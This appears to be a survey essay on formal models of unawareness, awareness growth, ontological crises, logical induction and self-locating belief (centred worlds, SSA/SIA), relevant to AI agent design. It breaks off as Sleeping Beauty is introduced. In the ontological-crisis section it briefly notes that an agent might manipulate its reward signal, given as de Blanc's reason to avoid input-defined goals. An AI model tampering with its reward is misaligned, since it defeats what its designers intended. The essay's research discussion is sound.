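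*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that her list of causal models may be incomplete. She cannot give weight to any missing models because she does not know what they are, so the paper represents this awareness separately from her beliefs about the listed models.

Some facts about the unknown can have ordinary probabilities. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers someone who samples objects that may be unlike any she has seen, such as a naturalist catching butterflies. Her belief space records only which catches belong to the same kind. After three catches there are five possible patterns, from all alike to all different. "The third butterfly is of a new kind" is an event in this space, so she can give it a probability without being able to describe the new kind.

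### The unawareness theorem

An economist or a safety researcher may want a formal model that includes the possibilities an agent has failed to think of. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proved that the usual way of modelling knowledge can't do this.

Their example is a person who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations could forbid his planned driveway. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because the question has never occurred to him. The standard model starts with a set of states and specifies, for each state, which states the agent considers possible there. The agent knows an event if it holds in every state that he considers possible. Dekel and colleagues add a rule that specifies in which states he is unaware of each event, and place three conditions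 on it:

- *Plausibility*: if he is unaware of an event, he doesn't know that it has happened, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.
- *KU introspection*: he never knows that he is unaware of a particular event, though he may well know that there is something he hasn't thought of.
- *AU introspection*: if he is unaware of an event, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Another condition on knowledge, called *necessitation*, requires the agent to know whatever is true in every state. The standard model meets it automatically, because anything true in every state is true in the states the agent considers possible.

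Together these conditions imply that the agent is never unaware of anything. *Unawareness* (Schipper 2014) gives a one-line proof. Suppose the agent is unaware of an event E. By AU introspection, he is unaware that he is unaware of E. By plausibility, he then doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of E. But by KU introspection, "he doesn't know that he is unaware of E" is true in every state. So he doesn't know something that is true in every state, which contradicts necessitation.

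Relaxing necessitation doesn't help much. If we require only that someone who knows an event also knows whatever follows from it, then an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. If we instead require only that someone who is aware of a claim knows trivial truths about it, such as that it implies itself, then an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

Dekel and colleagues traced the problem to two assumptions. The first is that every state is a real possibility, in which each claim is either true or false. The second is that what an agent knows about a claim depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They suggested dropping the first assumption, so that the states in the agent's mind can leave some claims neither true nor false. Later models often use several lists of states. In Schipper's example, the owner of a firm has thought of a lawsuit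 that would lower its value, and a potential buyer has thought of an innovation that would raise it, but neither has thought of the other's possibility. The analyst's list has four states, which cover both whether there is a lawsuit and whether there is an innovation. The owner's list has two states, lawsuit and no lawsuit, and the buyer's has two, innovation and no innovation. Each thinks the other's list has a single state, in which neither question comes up.

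Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, reply that the theorem doesn't show that standard models rule out unawareness. The proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state. But some states are in a model only to represent what the agent can't rule out, and there is no reason for the conditions to hold in those. If we require them only in states that represent real situations, a standard model with three states can contain an unaware agent.

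Fritz and Lederman then proved an impossibility result that avoids this objection. It assumes that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B, and that anyone aware of a denial is aware of what it denies. In a standard model, A is the same event as "A and a trivial truth", so anyone aware of A is aware of the trivial truth. That truth is the denial of a contradiction, so they are also aware of the contradiction. The contradiction is the same event as "the contradiction and B", so they are aware of B, whatever B is. Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by arguing that the assumption about "and" fails for some kinds of awareness. They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) also keeps the standard list of states, but changes the definition of knowledge instead.

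A program can still have a short list of possibilities. The dispute is about whether an analyst can use that same list to describe the program's blind spots.

### Adding a possibility to the list

Suppose an engineer tells the diagnostic program about overheating before it runs any checks. This adds a possibility to the program's belief space, which conditioning can't do. Such a change is called *awareness growth*.

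The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, if E and F are events on the old list, then

new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F).

If the program decides to give overheating 0.20, the rest scale down in proportion.

| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cut network cable | 0.30 | 0.24 |
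| Power failure | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Overheating | not on the list | 0.20 |

The rule gets its name because it runs conditioning backwards. If the program later rules out overheating, ordinary conditioning restores the first column. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility gets, so 0.01 or 0.90 would have been just as acceptable.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the rule is wrong in general, because a new possibility can change how we should interpret old evidence. In one of their examples, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday.

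A numerical example shows how this breaks the rule. Suppose he started with probability 0.1 for an affair and 0.9 for friendship, and gave a secret visit probability 0.4 if there was an affair and 0.01 if there was only friendship. After the visit, the probability of an affair is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.009), or about 0.82. When he thinks of the party, he realises that friends have more reason for secret visits than he had supposed, and raises the 0.01 to 0.1. The probability of an affair is now 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31. "Affair" and "friendship" were both on the old list, but the ratio of their probabilities has fallen from more than 4 to less than 1/2.

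The rule can't hold for every old event, even if one applies it to his starting beliefs, keeps the ratio of 0.1 to 0.9, and then updates on the visit again. "They are friends and there is a secret visit" was also an event on the old list, and its probability has gone from 0.009 to 0.09 while "affair and secret visit" stayed at 0.04. Somebody therefore has to choose which ratios to keep.

Awareness can also grow when someone notices a distinction that divides the possibilities already on the list. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a paper on checking conversations with language models, treats growth this way, splitting each possible world into copies that differ on the new proposition. Steele and Stefánsson have a counterexample for this case too. A person wondering whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy realises that the film's language could be easy or difficult. She expects it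 to be easy and associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely to her.

*Unforeseen Evidence* divides the change in such cases into two steps. First the list of possibilities grows, and then the agent conditions on whatever she has learned from becoming aware of the new ones. The whole change follows Karni and Vierø's rule only if she has learned nothing from becoming aware. This describes the examples reasonably well, but it doesn't give a program a way to work out how much it has learned from a suggestion about a birthday party.

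A system that acts also needs to know how good or bad the new possibility is. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) studies an agent that learns by trial and error and adds new states to its list as it comes across them. The analysis assumes that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. That may be sensible for a spacecraft looking for a safe route, but it would be a poor assumption for a system trying to find drugs better than those already known.

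### When the goal refers to the old list

Sometimes a system replaces its list of possibilities instead of adding to it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers described its goal using classical physics, such as keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it is no longer obvious which of the new states meet the goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the agent's model of what exists.

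One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the programmers want, and the agent might manipulate the signal.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate each new state into a probability distribution over the old states, and to value the new state by averaging the old states' values under that distribution. A second translation goes from old states to new ones. To test a pair of translations, he translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same test applies in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. He measured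 the mismatches by relative entropy, added them up, and had a program search for the translations with the lowest total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five squares. The table below shows how the best translation the program found matches the squares. De Blanc's goal is in the third column, and the fourth shows what the same translation would do to a different goal.

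| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would want. An agent that was supposed to stand on the third square now goes to the fourth. That is correct if "third square" meant "next to the right end", but wrong if it meant "two steps from the left end". In the old model, these were the same square.

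De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also has trouble with symmetry. Suppose the goal is to be in the first of two rooms that look the same, and the agent's only action is to switch rooms. Swapping the rooms in the translation doesn't change any prediction, so the method can't determine which room in the new model corresponds to the goal.

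Demski and Garrabrant point out that people keep their values when theories of fundamental physics change, because what they value is not defined at that level. People did not stop caring about their friends when physicists gave up classical atoms. This suggests defining an AI system's goals in terms of everyday objects. But everyday categories can change too, and MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a shorter web version of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, lists that case among its open questions.

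### A distant digit of pi

The missing possibilities discussed so far could all have been true, but a system with limited computing power also has to consider possibilities that could not be true.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi. The digit is the same in every possible world, and a computer can work it out. But a program that has to bet on the digit before calculating it must consider all ten values, even though nine of them are impossible. If it has no shortcut, the sensible probability for each is 1/10.

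The standard theory doesn't allow this. It implies that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a logical truth, and every statement implies a logical truth. So "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner knows every consequence of what she believes.

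Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that mathematicians had "quite a bit of evidence" for the Riemann hypothesis. A logically omniscient reasoner would not need this evidence, because it would already know whether the hypothesis follows from the axioms. A mathematician who has to decide whether to rely on an unsettled conjecture needs a probability between 0 and 1. The same problem arises outside mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent could know the exact laws and starting conditions of its universe and still be uncertain about most of what follows from them.

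Demski and Garrabrant explain why a program runs into trouble if it starts with probabilities over mathematical claims and conditions on each theorem as someone proves it. No computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so every hypothesis that the program can represent is wrong somewhere. This is misspecification again, and the program's beliefs can swing back and forth as it learns more theorems. Likelihoods are also a problem, as they were for the catch-all, because a program that hasn't worked out what a hypothesis predicts can't tell how much a correct prediction should raise that hypothesis's probability.

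### Prices on sentences

*Logical induction* replaces conditioning with a market. Garrabrant and colleagues start with a formal language that can express claims about numbers and computer programs. Each sentence in the language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The system's probability for a sentence is the price of its share, which the system updates every day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

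Traders buy and sell shares at the system's prices. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, under these assignments, its losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a system whose prices no trader can exploit.

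This resembles the betting argument for the ordinary rules of probability but is less demanding. Ordinary coherence protects a reasoner from every set of bets that is sure to lose, and recognising all of those would take logical omniscience. A logical inductor has to withstand only strategies that an efficient program could find. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm and proved that it meets this requirement.

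Many of the guarantees hold because a trader could profit if they failed. Suppose the system keeps pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 5 cents for later and later digits. If the digits have no pattern that an efficient strategy could use, a tenth of these shares will pay $1, so a trader who buys them gets back 10 cents on average for every 5 cents spent. The trader can limit its possible losses by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, while its profits keep growing. So the price must approach 10 cents. If there were an efficient way to predict the digits, another trader would use it, and the prices would eventually follow the pattern.

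The same reasoning applies to theorems. Suppose that, for each input, it is provable that a certain program never outputs a number above 10. A trader can buy shares in "the output on input n is at most 10" whenever the price is below 99 cents, since every share eventually pays $1. The prices for successive inputs must therefore approach $1, and can do so long before anyone runs the program on those inputs.

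Another guarantee is that if a sentence can't be disproved, its price doesn't fall to zero in the limit. Otherwise a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, and end up with an unlimited number of shares in something that might be true for at most $1 in total. On any given day the algorithm prices only finitely many sentences and leaves the rest at zero, but trading can raise those prices later. Zeros were a bigger problem for the diagnostic program because it updated by multiplication, which can't change a zero.

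Sentences about the prices themselves can leave the market with no stable price. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this paradox by requiring traders to respond to prices gradually. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, which allows the market to settle on a price.

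These guarantees apply only in the long run, not on any particular day. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the system would still count as a logical inductor. So there is no guarantee about the 87,653rd digit of pi, only about the long-run pattern over more and more distant digits. There is also no general way to compute how long the prices will take to become good. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run but has been useful in theory.

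*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using a logical inductor in games between programs that can read each other's code. An existing design called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds no proof within its time limit, it has no estimate of how likely cooperation is. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and update it while the search for a proof continues.

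The designer of a logical inductor still has to choose its language in advance. The inductor can assign a probability to any sentence in that language, including sentences that will turn out to be contradictory. But if the language can't express overheating, the inductor can't assign it a probability, however long it runs.

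## Adding who, where and when to a possible world

A language could have a sentence for every fact about the world and still have no words for "I", "here" and "now". The philosopher John Perry showed why such words matter with a story about a supermarket. He was following a trail of spilled sugar around a tall counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to fix it.

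Perry already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and it is hard to state what he then learned without using "I". Better descriptions don't help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Perry could have believed that the bearded man in the blue shirt was making a mess, or even that John Perry was, and kept walking because he didn't realise that he was that man. The other shoppers could have believed the same things without checking their own carts. Similarly, if a bear attacks one of two hikers, both may agree about which of them it is attacking, but the one under attack curls into a ball and the other runs for help.

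Perry didn't know every impersonal fact about the supermarket, and learning more of them might have corrected his mistake. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and so know every impersonal fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. But neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from.

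Some philosophers distrust intuitions about cases this strange. In ordinary life, people nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves, so only an odd story can remove every impersonal clue. The hiker example is better evidence in this respect, because apart from the bear it describes an ordinary situation.

### Centred worlds

A centred world can be written as a pair (w, c), where w is a possible world and c, the centre, is the position marked in w. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, gives a test for distinguishing events about the world from events about the believer's place in it. An event is *uncentred* if, whenever it contains one position in a world, it contains every position in that world. Otherwise it is *centred*. In the example of the program on one server or three, Tails is uncentred, but "this copy runs on server 1" is centred,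 because it contains T1 but not T2 or T3.

Lewis took a property to be the set of all possible individuals that have it, and believing something to be ascribing a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Either everyone in a world has that property or nobody does. Living on the tallest mountain is different, because one god has that property and the other lacks it. Beliefs about the world are therefore a special case of beliefs about oneself.

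This also explains how two people can share a belief that is true for only one of them. Perry imagined a madman called Heimson who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson and Hume both believe "I am Hume", but only Hume is right. If this belief were only about what the world is like, it would be true for both or false for both, since they belong to the same world. On Lewis's account, each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, which only Hume has.

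Goals can depend on the centre too. Lewis borrowed an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a dog is chasing a cat that wants to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain one cat safe on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws. The cat wants to be the first cat in such a world and fears being the second.

Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little change. We replace worlds with centred worlds, then assign probabilities and utilities as before. He illustrated this with Lingens, the amnesiac in the library. Suppose Lingens has worked out that he is either in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener Library, where it is up. He also knows that each library has a lost amnesiac. A world where both amnesiacs go down is good for the one at Stanford and bad for the one at Harvard, so Lingens can't give that world a single value.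 If he thinks he is at Stanford with probability 0.7, then the centred event that he gets out by going down also has probability 0.7.

The rule for updating beliefs has to change more than Lewis first supposed. In another of Perry's examples, a professor with a noon meeting is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon. Conditioning on new evidence never lowers a certainty, so if he updates only by conditioning, he will still be certain at noon and miss the meeting. The diagnostic program was likewise unable to raise a probability of zero, but the professor's belief was correct when he formed it.

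Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, avoid this by conditioning the original prior on everything the agent knows now. At noon, the professor no longer knows "it is before noon", so does not condition on it. Other philosophers keep yesterday's beliefs but translate them, so that the probability someone gave on Wednesday to "it is raining today" becomes her probability on Thursday for "it rained yesterday".

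### What can serve as a centre

A centre should pick out exactly one position that a believer might occupy. In *What Are Centered Worlds?*, Liao (2012) goes through the usual candidates for a centre and finds a counterexample to each.

Quine suggested using a point in space and time as the centre. For a cat, he chose the centre of gravity of its pineal gland. Liao supposes that a conscious ghost is in exactly the same place as Perry when Perry realises that he is the messy shopper. Only Perry is the messy shopper, but he and the ghost have the same centre because they share a point in space and time. Milano gives a similar example without a ghost, in which several characters in a computer simulation always have the same virtual coordinates. Marking a body instead of a point wouldn't help if two minds could share one body.

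The most common definition of a centre uses a person and a time. In Liao's counterexample, an older Perry travels back to the moment of the discovery and stands elsewhere. Both men are John Perry at that time, but only the younger one is the messy shopper. Milano replies that time travel may be incoherent, in which case the story would not refute the definition. But copied software raises the same problem without time travel. If the program on three servers counts as one individual, then "this program, now" picks out all three copies. Counting each copy as an individual solves this, but it requires deciding how to count individuals before using them as centres.

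*Personal time*, which follows the changes in a person's life, can separate the two Perrys. The older man has more memories and less hair, so he is later in personal time. But personal time can't separate the moments in the life of someone who lives forever in a world where nothing changes, always feeling the same pain. This person could be at any of many moments, even though nothing in their life distinguishes one from another.

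That case is also a reason not to use an experience as the centre. If the centre were only what the believer experiences, all the moments of the unchanging life would count as a single position. T1, T2 and T3 would also count as a single position, because the copies on the three servers receive the same input. The belief space would then have no event for "this copy runs on server 2".

Even a place, a person and a time together don't distinguish a time-travelling ghost from his younger self if the two occupy the same place. Liao generalises this example. For any list of features that leaves something out, we can imagine two individuals who match on every listed feature but differ on a missing one.

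The recipe would not work against a list of every feature. But if a feature is a set of possible individuals, as Lewis thought, it is circular to use features to explain what makes individuals distinct. Liao prefers to treat possible individuals as basic and to use places and times as convenient labels for them. He admits that this leaves centres somewhat mysterious, but he thinks we should expect some mystery, because learning who one is seems different from learning which features some individual has.

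Milano doubts that one definition has to serve every purpose. A sailor lost at sea may reason that he would see land if he were near the coast, and he sees none, so he must be far out. His reasoning covers positions that nobody occupies, so map coordinates suit it better than individuals do. Likewise, the designer of a copied program could use server addresses, as long as no two copies run at the same address.

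### Doing without centres

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses centred worlds to describe a believer's state of mind, but he holds that what the person believes is always an ordinary proposition about which world is actual. One way to apply this to the two gods is to add a second world, exactly like theirs except that the gods have traded places. A god who doesn't know which mountain he is on then doesn't know which of these two worlds he lives in. This requires *haecceities*, which are facts about which individual is which that don't follow from what the individuals are like. Stalnaker conceded that his approach needs them.

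Its advantage is a simple account of conversation. When Andy tells Mike "my trousers are on fire", Mike should come to believe that Andy's trousers are on fire, not that his own are. If that is what Andy has communicated, both men can believe the same thing, and each can work out what it means for him.

Lewis had an answer to the objection that the gods might have traded places. Suppose we tell the god on the tallest mountain that his world is the original one. That world still has two mountains, and for all he knows he could be on either. If he says "I am on the tallest mountain", he expresses a proposition he already knows, since he knows all the true ones, but he doesn't know that his sentence expresses it. A defender of ordinary worlds can reply that nobody could know which of the two worlds was actual without knowing which god he was. The dispute is then about whether a god could know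 every true proposition and still not know which god he is, as Lewis described.

The two approaches can give a designer nearly the same belief space. Instead of one Tails world with three positions, the designer could list three Tails worlds that differ only in whether this particular copy is on server 1, 2 or 3. The list has the same number of outcomes, and the designer still has to decide how to divide the probability of Tails among them.

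Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Ofra Magidor argue that Perry's and Lewis's cases reveal nothing special about beliefs about oneself. In Cappelen and Dever's version of the supermarket story, a shopper wants to tell Clark Kent that Kent is making a mess. The shopper keeps walking past Superman until he realises that Superman is Clark Kent. His behaviour then changes, as Perry's did, although he was never confused about who he himself was. This is a version of *Frege's puzzle*, the problem of how someone can believe something about a thing under one name and not under another. The three philosophers say that a good solution to that puzzle should also handle Perry's case.

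Cappelen and Dever also deny that we need self-locating beliefs to explain action. They describe a god who can close a door just by thinking "The door is closed", so he needs no thought about himself. In another example, Mike's trousers are on fire. Mike and Andy both believe this, and both want Mike to roll on the ground. Mike rolls and Andy doesn't because only Mike can directly make Mike roll, so they differ in ability and not in belief.

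Software can sometimes work like this god. If any copy could order the deletion of the files on server 2 and the network carried out the order, no copy would have to know where it was running. But a copy that can delete only its own files has to know whether it is on server 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly replies that even if some possible agent could act without self-locating beliefs, human beings might not be able to. It adds that such beliefs may be the simplest explanation of why people's plans and hopes are so often about one particular individual.

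Milano replies that centred worlds form a set of outcomes like any other, so the ordinary rules of probability apply to them directly. The alternative theories that Magidor considers don't extend to self-locating possibilities as easily. This is a good reason for a designer to use centred worlds, though it doesn't prove that beliefs about oneself are a special kind of belief.

### A red room in a hotel

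The sceptics' arguments are mostly about action, but Dorr and Arntzenius give an everyday example in which self-location matters to evidence. A woman and 20 friends have booked all the rooms in a 21-room hotel. She remembers reading about the rooms' colours, but not whether all but one are red or only one is, and she thinks the two equally likely. They each pick a room at random, and hers turns out to be red.

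If there are 20 red rooms, the probability that she gets one is 20/21. If there is one, it is 1/21. Her prior odds were even, so the new odds are

(1/2 × 20/21) / (1/2 × 1/21) = 20 to 1.

If she conditions only on "someone is in a red room", she learns nothing. The friends fill the whole hotel, so this was already certain under both hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After "my room is red" | After "someone is in a red room" |
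|---|---|---|---|
| 20 red rooms | 1/2 | 20/21 | 1/2 |
| 1 red room | 1/2 | 1/21 | 1/2 |

The first answer is clearly right. The number of red rooms is a fact about the hotel, not about her position in it, so centred evidence can bear on uncentred questions. This case is easy because the rooms were chosen at random, which determines how likely she was to end up in each one, whereas the copies were not assigned to servers at random.

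If the woman knows that she is Anna, she can get the same 20 to 1 from "Anna's room is red", an ordinary fact about the world, so the case doesn't refute Stalnaker. It does count against relying only on *qualitative* evidence, which describes what sorts of people and things exist without identifying any particular one. Several writers, including the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Meacham, have nevertheless defended the *relevance-limiting thesis*, that only qualitative evidence matters when the hypotheses are qualitative.

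They can answer the hotel case by pointing out that the woman's qualitative evidence is much richer than "someone is in a red room". It includes the pattern of light on the wall, the sounds in the corridor and all her memories. Suppose each person in a red room has a one-in-a-billion chance of fitting that whole description. The probability that someone fits it is then about 20 in a billion if there are 20 red rooms, and one in a billion if there is one. The ratio is 20 to 1, as it should be. Dorr and Arntzenius object that this makes the pattern of light crucial to the answer, even though it is irrelevant to the question.

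This answer works only when a second person is very unlikely to fit the description. Dorr and Arntzenius consider two theories about a universe with a vast but finite population. According to one, a physical parameter is 34.31, and according to the other it is 34.59. Many people throughout the universe do an experiment to measure it. About 1/20 of them get the result 34.31 if the first theory is true, and about 1/1000 if the second is. Someone who gets 34.31 should take this to favour the first theory by 50 to 1.

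Suppose instead that she conditions on "someone who fits my full description got 34.31", and that each experimenter has a one-in-a-trillion chance of fitting the rest of the description. Her updated beliefs then depend on how many people do the experiment.

| Number of experimenters | Probability of a match if the value is 34.31 | Probability of a match if the value is 34.59 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
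| 10⁹ | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 50 |
| 10¹⁵ | nearly 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 1 |

With 10¹⁸ experimenters, somebody would almost certainly fit the description and get 34.31 under either theory, so the measurement gives no evidence about which is true. Under the thesis, a match is also evidence for a larger population, because if the value is 34.31, a match is about 20,000 times as probable with 10¹⁸ experimenters as with 10⁹. Someone who accepts the thesis would therefore shift towards theories with enormous populations, and then be unable to use experiments to choose between them.

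The statistician Radford Neal defends a version called *full non-indexical conditioning*, which uses everything a person perceives and remembers. Dorr and Arntzenius report that this evidence is so detailed that a second person is likely to have the same evidence only if the population is around 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, a one followed by ten billion zeros. Neal proposes to ignore the possibility that the population is that large. Dorr and Arntzenius call this "patently unreasonable", and cosmologists take seriously theories in which every possible observation occurs somewhere.

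One could make the description finer still by including the exact values of continuous quantities in the person's mental state, so that nobody else could match it even in an infinite universe. But then the evidence has probability zero, so the ordinary formula for conditioning doesn't apply. Dorr and Arntzenius also doubt that the beliefs of creatures like us could track any quantity so exactly.

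### Agreeing to disagree

Centred beliefs also affect whether people who share their information should end up agreeing. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, two people who start with the same prior and update by conditioning can't "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for some event are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on, the probabilities are equal.

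Caie shows in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief* that this can fail when the prior covers centred worlds, even for events that are only about the world. His example has two worlds and two people, whom we can call Ann and Bob. Both people exist in both worlds, and they share a prior over who and where they might be.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Being Ann | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Being Bob | 3/8 | 1/8 |

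Each world has a prior probability of 1/2. Ann knows that she is Ann, so her probability for world 1 is (1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4. Bob knows that he is Bob, so his is 3/4. Each knows the other's probability and how the other reached it, but neither is mistaken, and neither has a reason to change their own probability. With ordinary worlds, everything they know has to be compatible with the actual world, so the possibilities they leave open must overlap. Here the possibilities don't overlap, because each leaves open only their own positions.

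This prior is peculiar because it makes being Bob three times as likely as being Ann in world 1. If it weighted the positions within each world equally, Ann and Bob would agree. Caie proves that equal weights guarantee agreement about the world under three conditions: it is common knowledge what everyone knows, it is common knowledge that each person knows what she herself knows, and the group includes everyone its members might turn out to be.

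Agreement can fail if someone is left out of the group. Suppose there are now three worlds and a third person, Carl, and all nine positions have equal weight. Ann and Carl each know what the other knows, and neither can tell which world is actual. Carl knows who he is, so he could be in any of three positions, and he gives world 3 a probability of 1/3. But in world 3, Bob has the same information as Ann, so she could be herself in any of the three worlds or Bob in world 3. Two of these four positions are in world 3, so she gives it a probability of 1/2.

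If Ann also knew that she was the person whose information Carl knew about, she could rule out being Bob, and both would give world 3 a probability of 1/3. Without that knowledge, a different prior can still make them agree. Caie proves that there is always some prior that guarantees agreement about the world among people who know this much about one another. Here, halving the weights of being Ann and being Bob in world 3 lowers Ann's probability for that world to 1/3, matching Carl's, but it also makes being Ann there only half as likely as being Carl there.

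## How to divide a world's probability among the positions in it

Whether Ann and Carl agreed about world 3 depended on how their prior split each world's probability among the people in it. The program on one server or three is a simpler case of the same problem. The fair coin gives Heads and Tails a probability of 1/2 each, and a designer who wants the program to reason about its location has to turn those two probabilities into four, one for each of H1, T1, T2 and T3.

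### Two rules for the copied program

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two best-known rules in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in her *reference class*, the group she treats herself as drawn from. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she also treats her own existence as evidence that there are many observers.

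Both rules extend a prior over worlds to a prior over centred worlds. Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, let n(w) be the number of positions in w that belong to the reference class, and let Q(w, c) be the probability of being at position c in w. If we ignore worlds without observers, the rules are

SSA: Q(w, c) = P(w) / n(w)

SIA: Q(w, c) = P(w) / T, where T = Σ P(v) × n(v), summed over all worlds v.

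SSA splits each world's probability equally among its positions, so the worlds keep the probabilities they started with. SIA gives every position the full prior of its world, then divides each of these values by the same number, T, so that they add up to 1. A world's share therefore grows with the number of positions in it. For the copied program, T is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2, so each position gets (1/2) / 2 = 1/4.

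| Position | SSA | SIA | SSA after "I am on server 1" | SIA after "I am on server 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| T1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| T2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| T3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule gives an awkward result. Under SIA, a copy that knows only that it is running gives heads a probability of just 1/4. SSA avoids that, but under SSA a copy that learns it is on server 1 gives heads 3/4. Server 1 runs the program either way, so the operators could start it today and toss the coin tomorrow. The copy there would then be 75% sure that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. This violates a principle that Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues call *deference to future chance* in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*.

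Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell give a way to get SIA's numbers by ordinary conditioning. They add a *null centre* to each world, for the possibility that this world is actual and I don't exist in it. The largest population here is three, so each real position gets a third of its world's probability, which is 1/6. The three positions in Tails use up all of its probability, while the one in Heads leaves 1/3 for the null centre. Heads and Tails still have probability 1/2 each. Conditioning on "I exist" then removes the null centre, and the four remaining sixths become quarters.

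This works only if there is a largest possible population. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that the probability of my existing can't keep rising in proportion to the number of observers, because it can't go above 1. Someone who wants SIA's results without a cap on the population has to favour populous worlds in the prior itself.

*Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* (Gunter, 2019) shows that SIA and SSA are special cases of one formula, in which a position's probability is proportional to P(w) × μ, where μ is the position's weight. Setting μ to 1 everywhere gives SIA, and setting it to 1/n(w) gives SSA. Other weights are possible, such as a lower μ for observers who are barely conscious.

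### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga made the same structure famous in 2000 with a story about one person at different times. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. Whatever the result, they wake her on Monday, then give her a drug that erases her memory of that day. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

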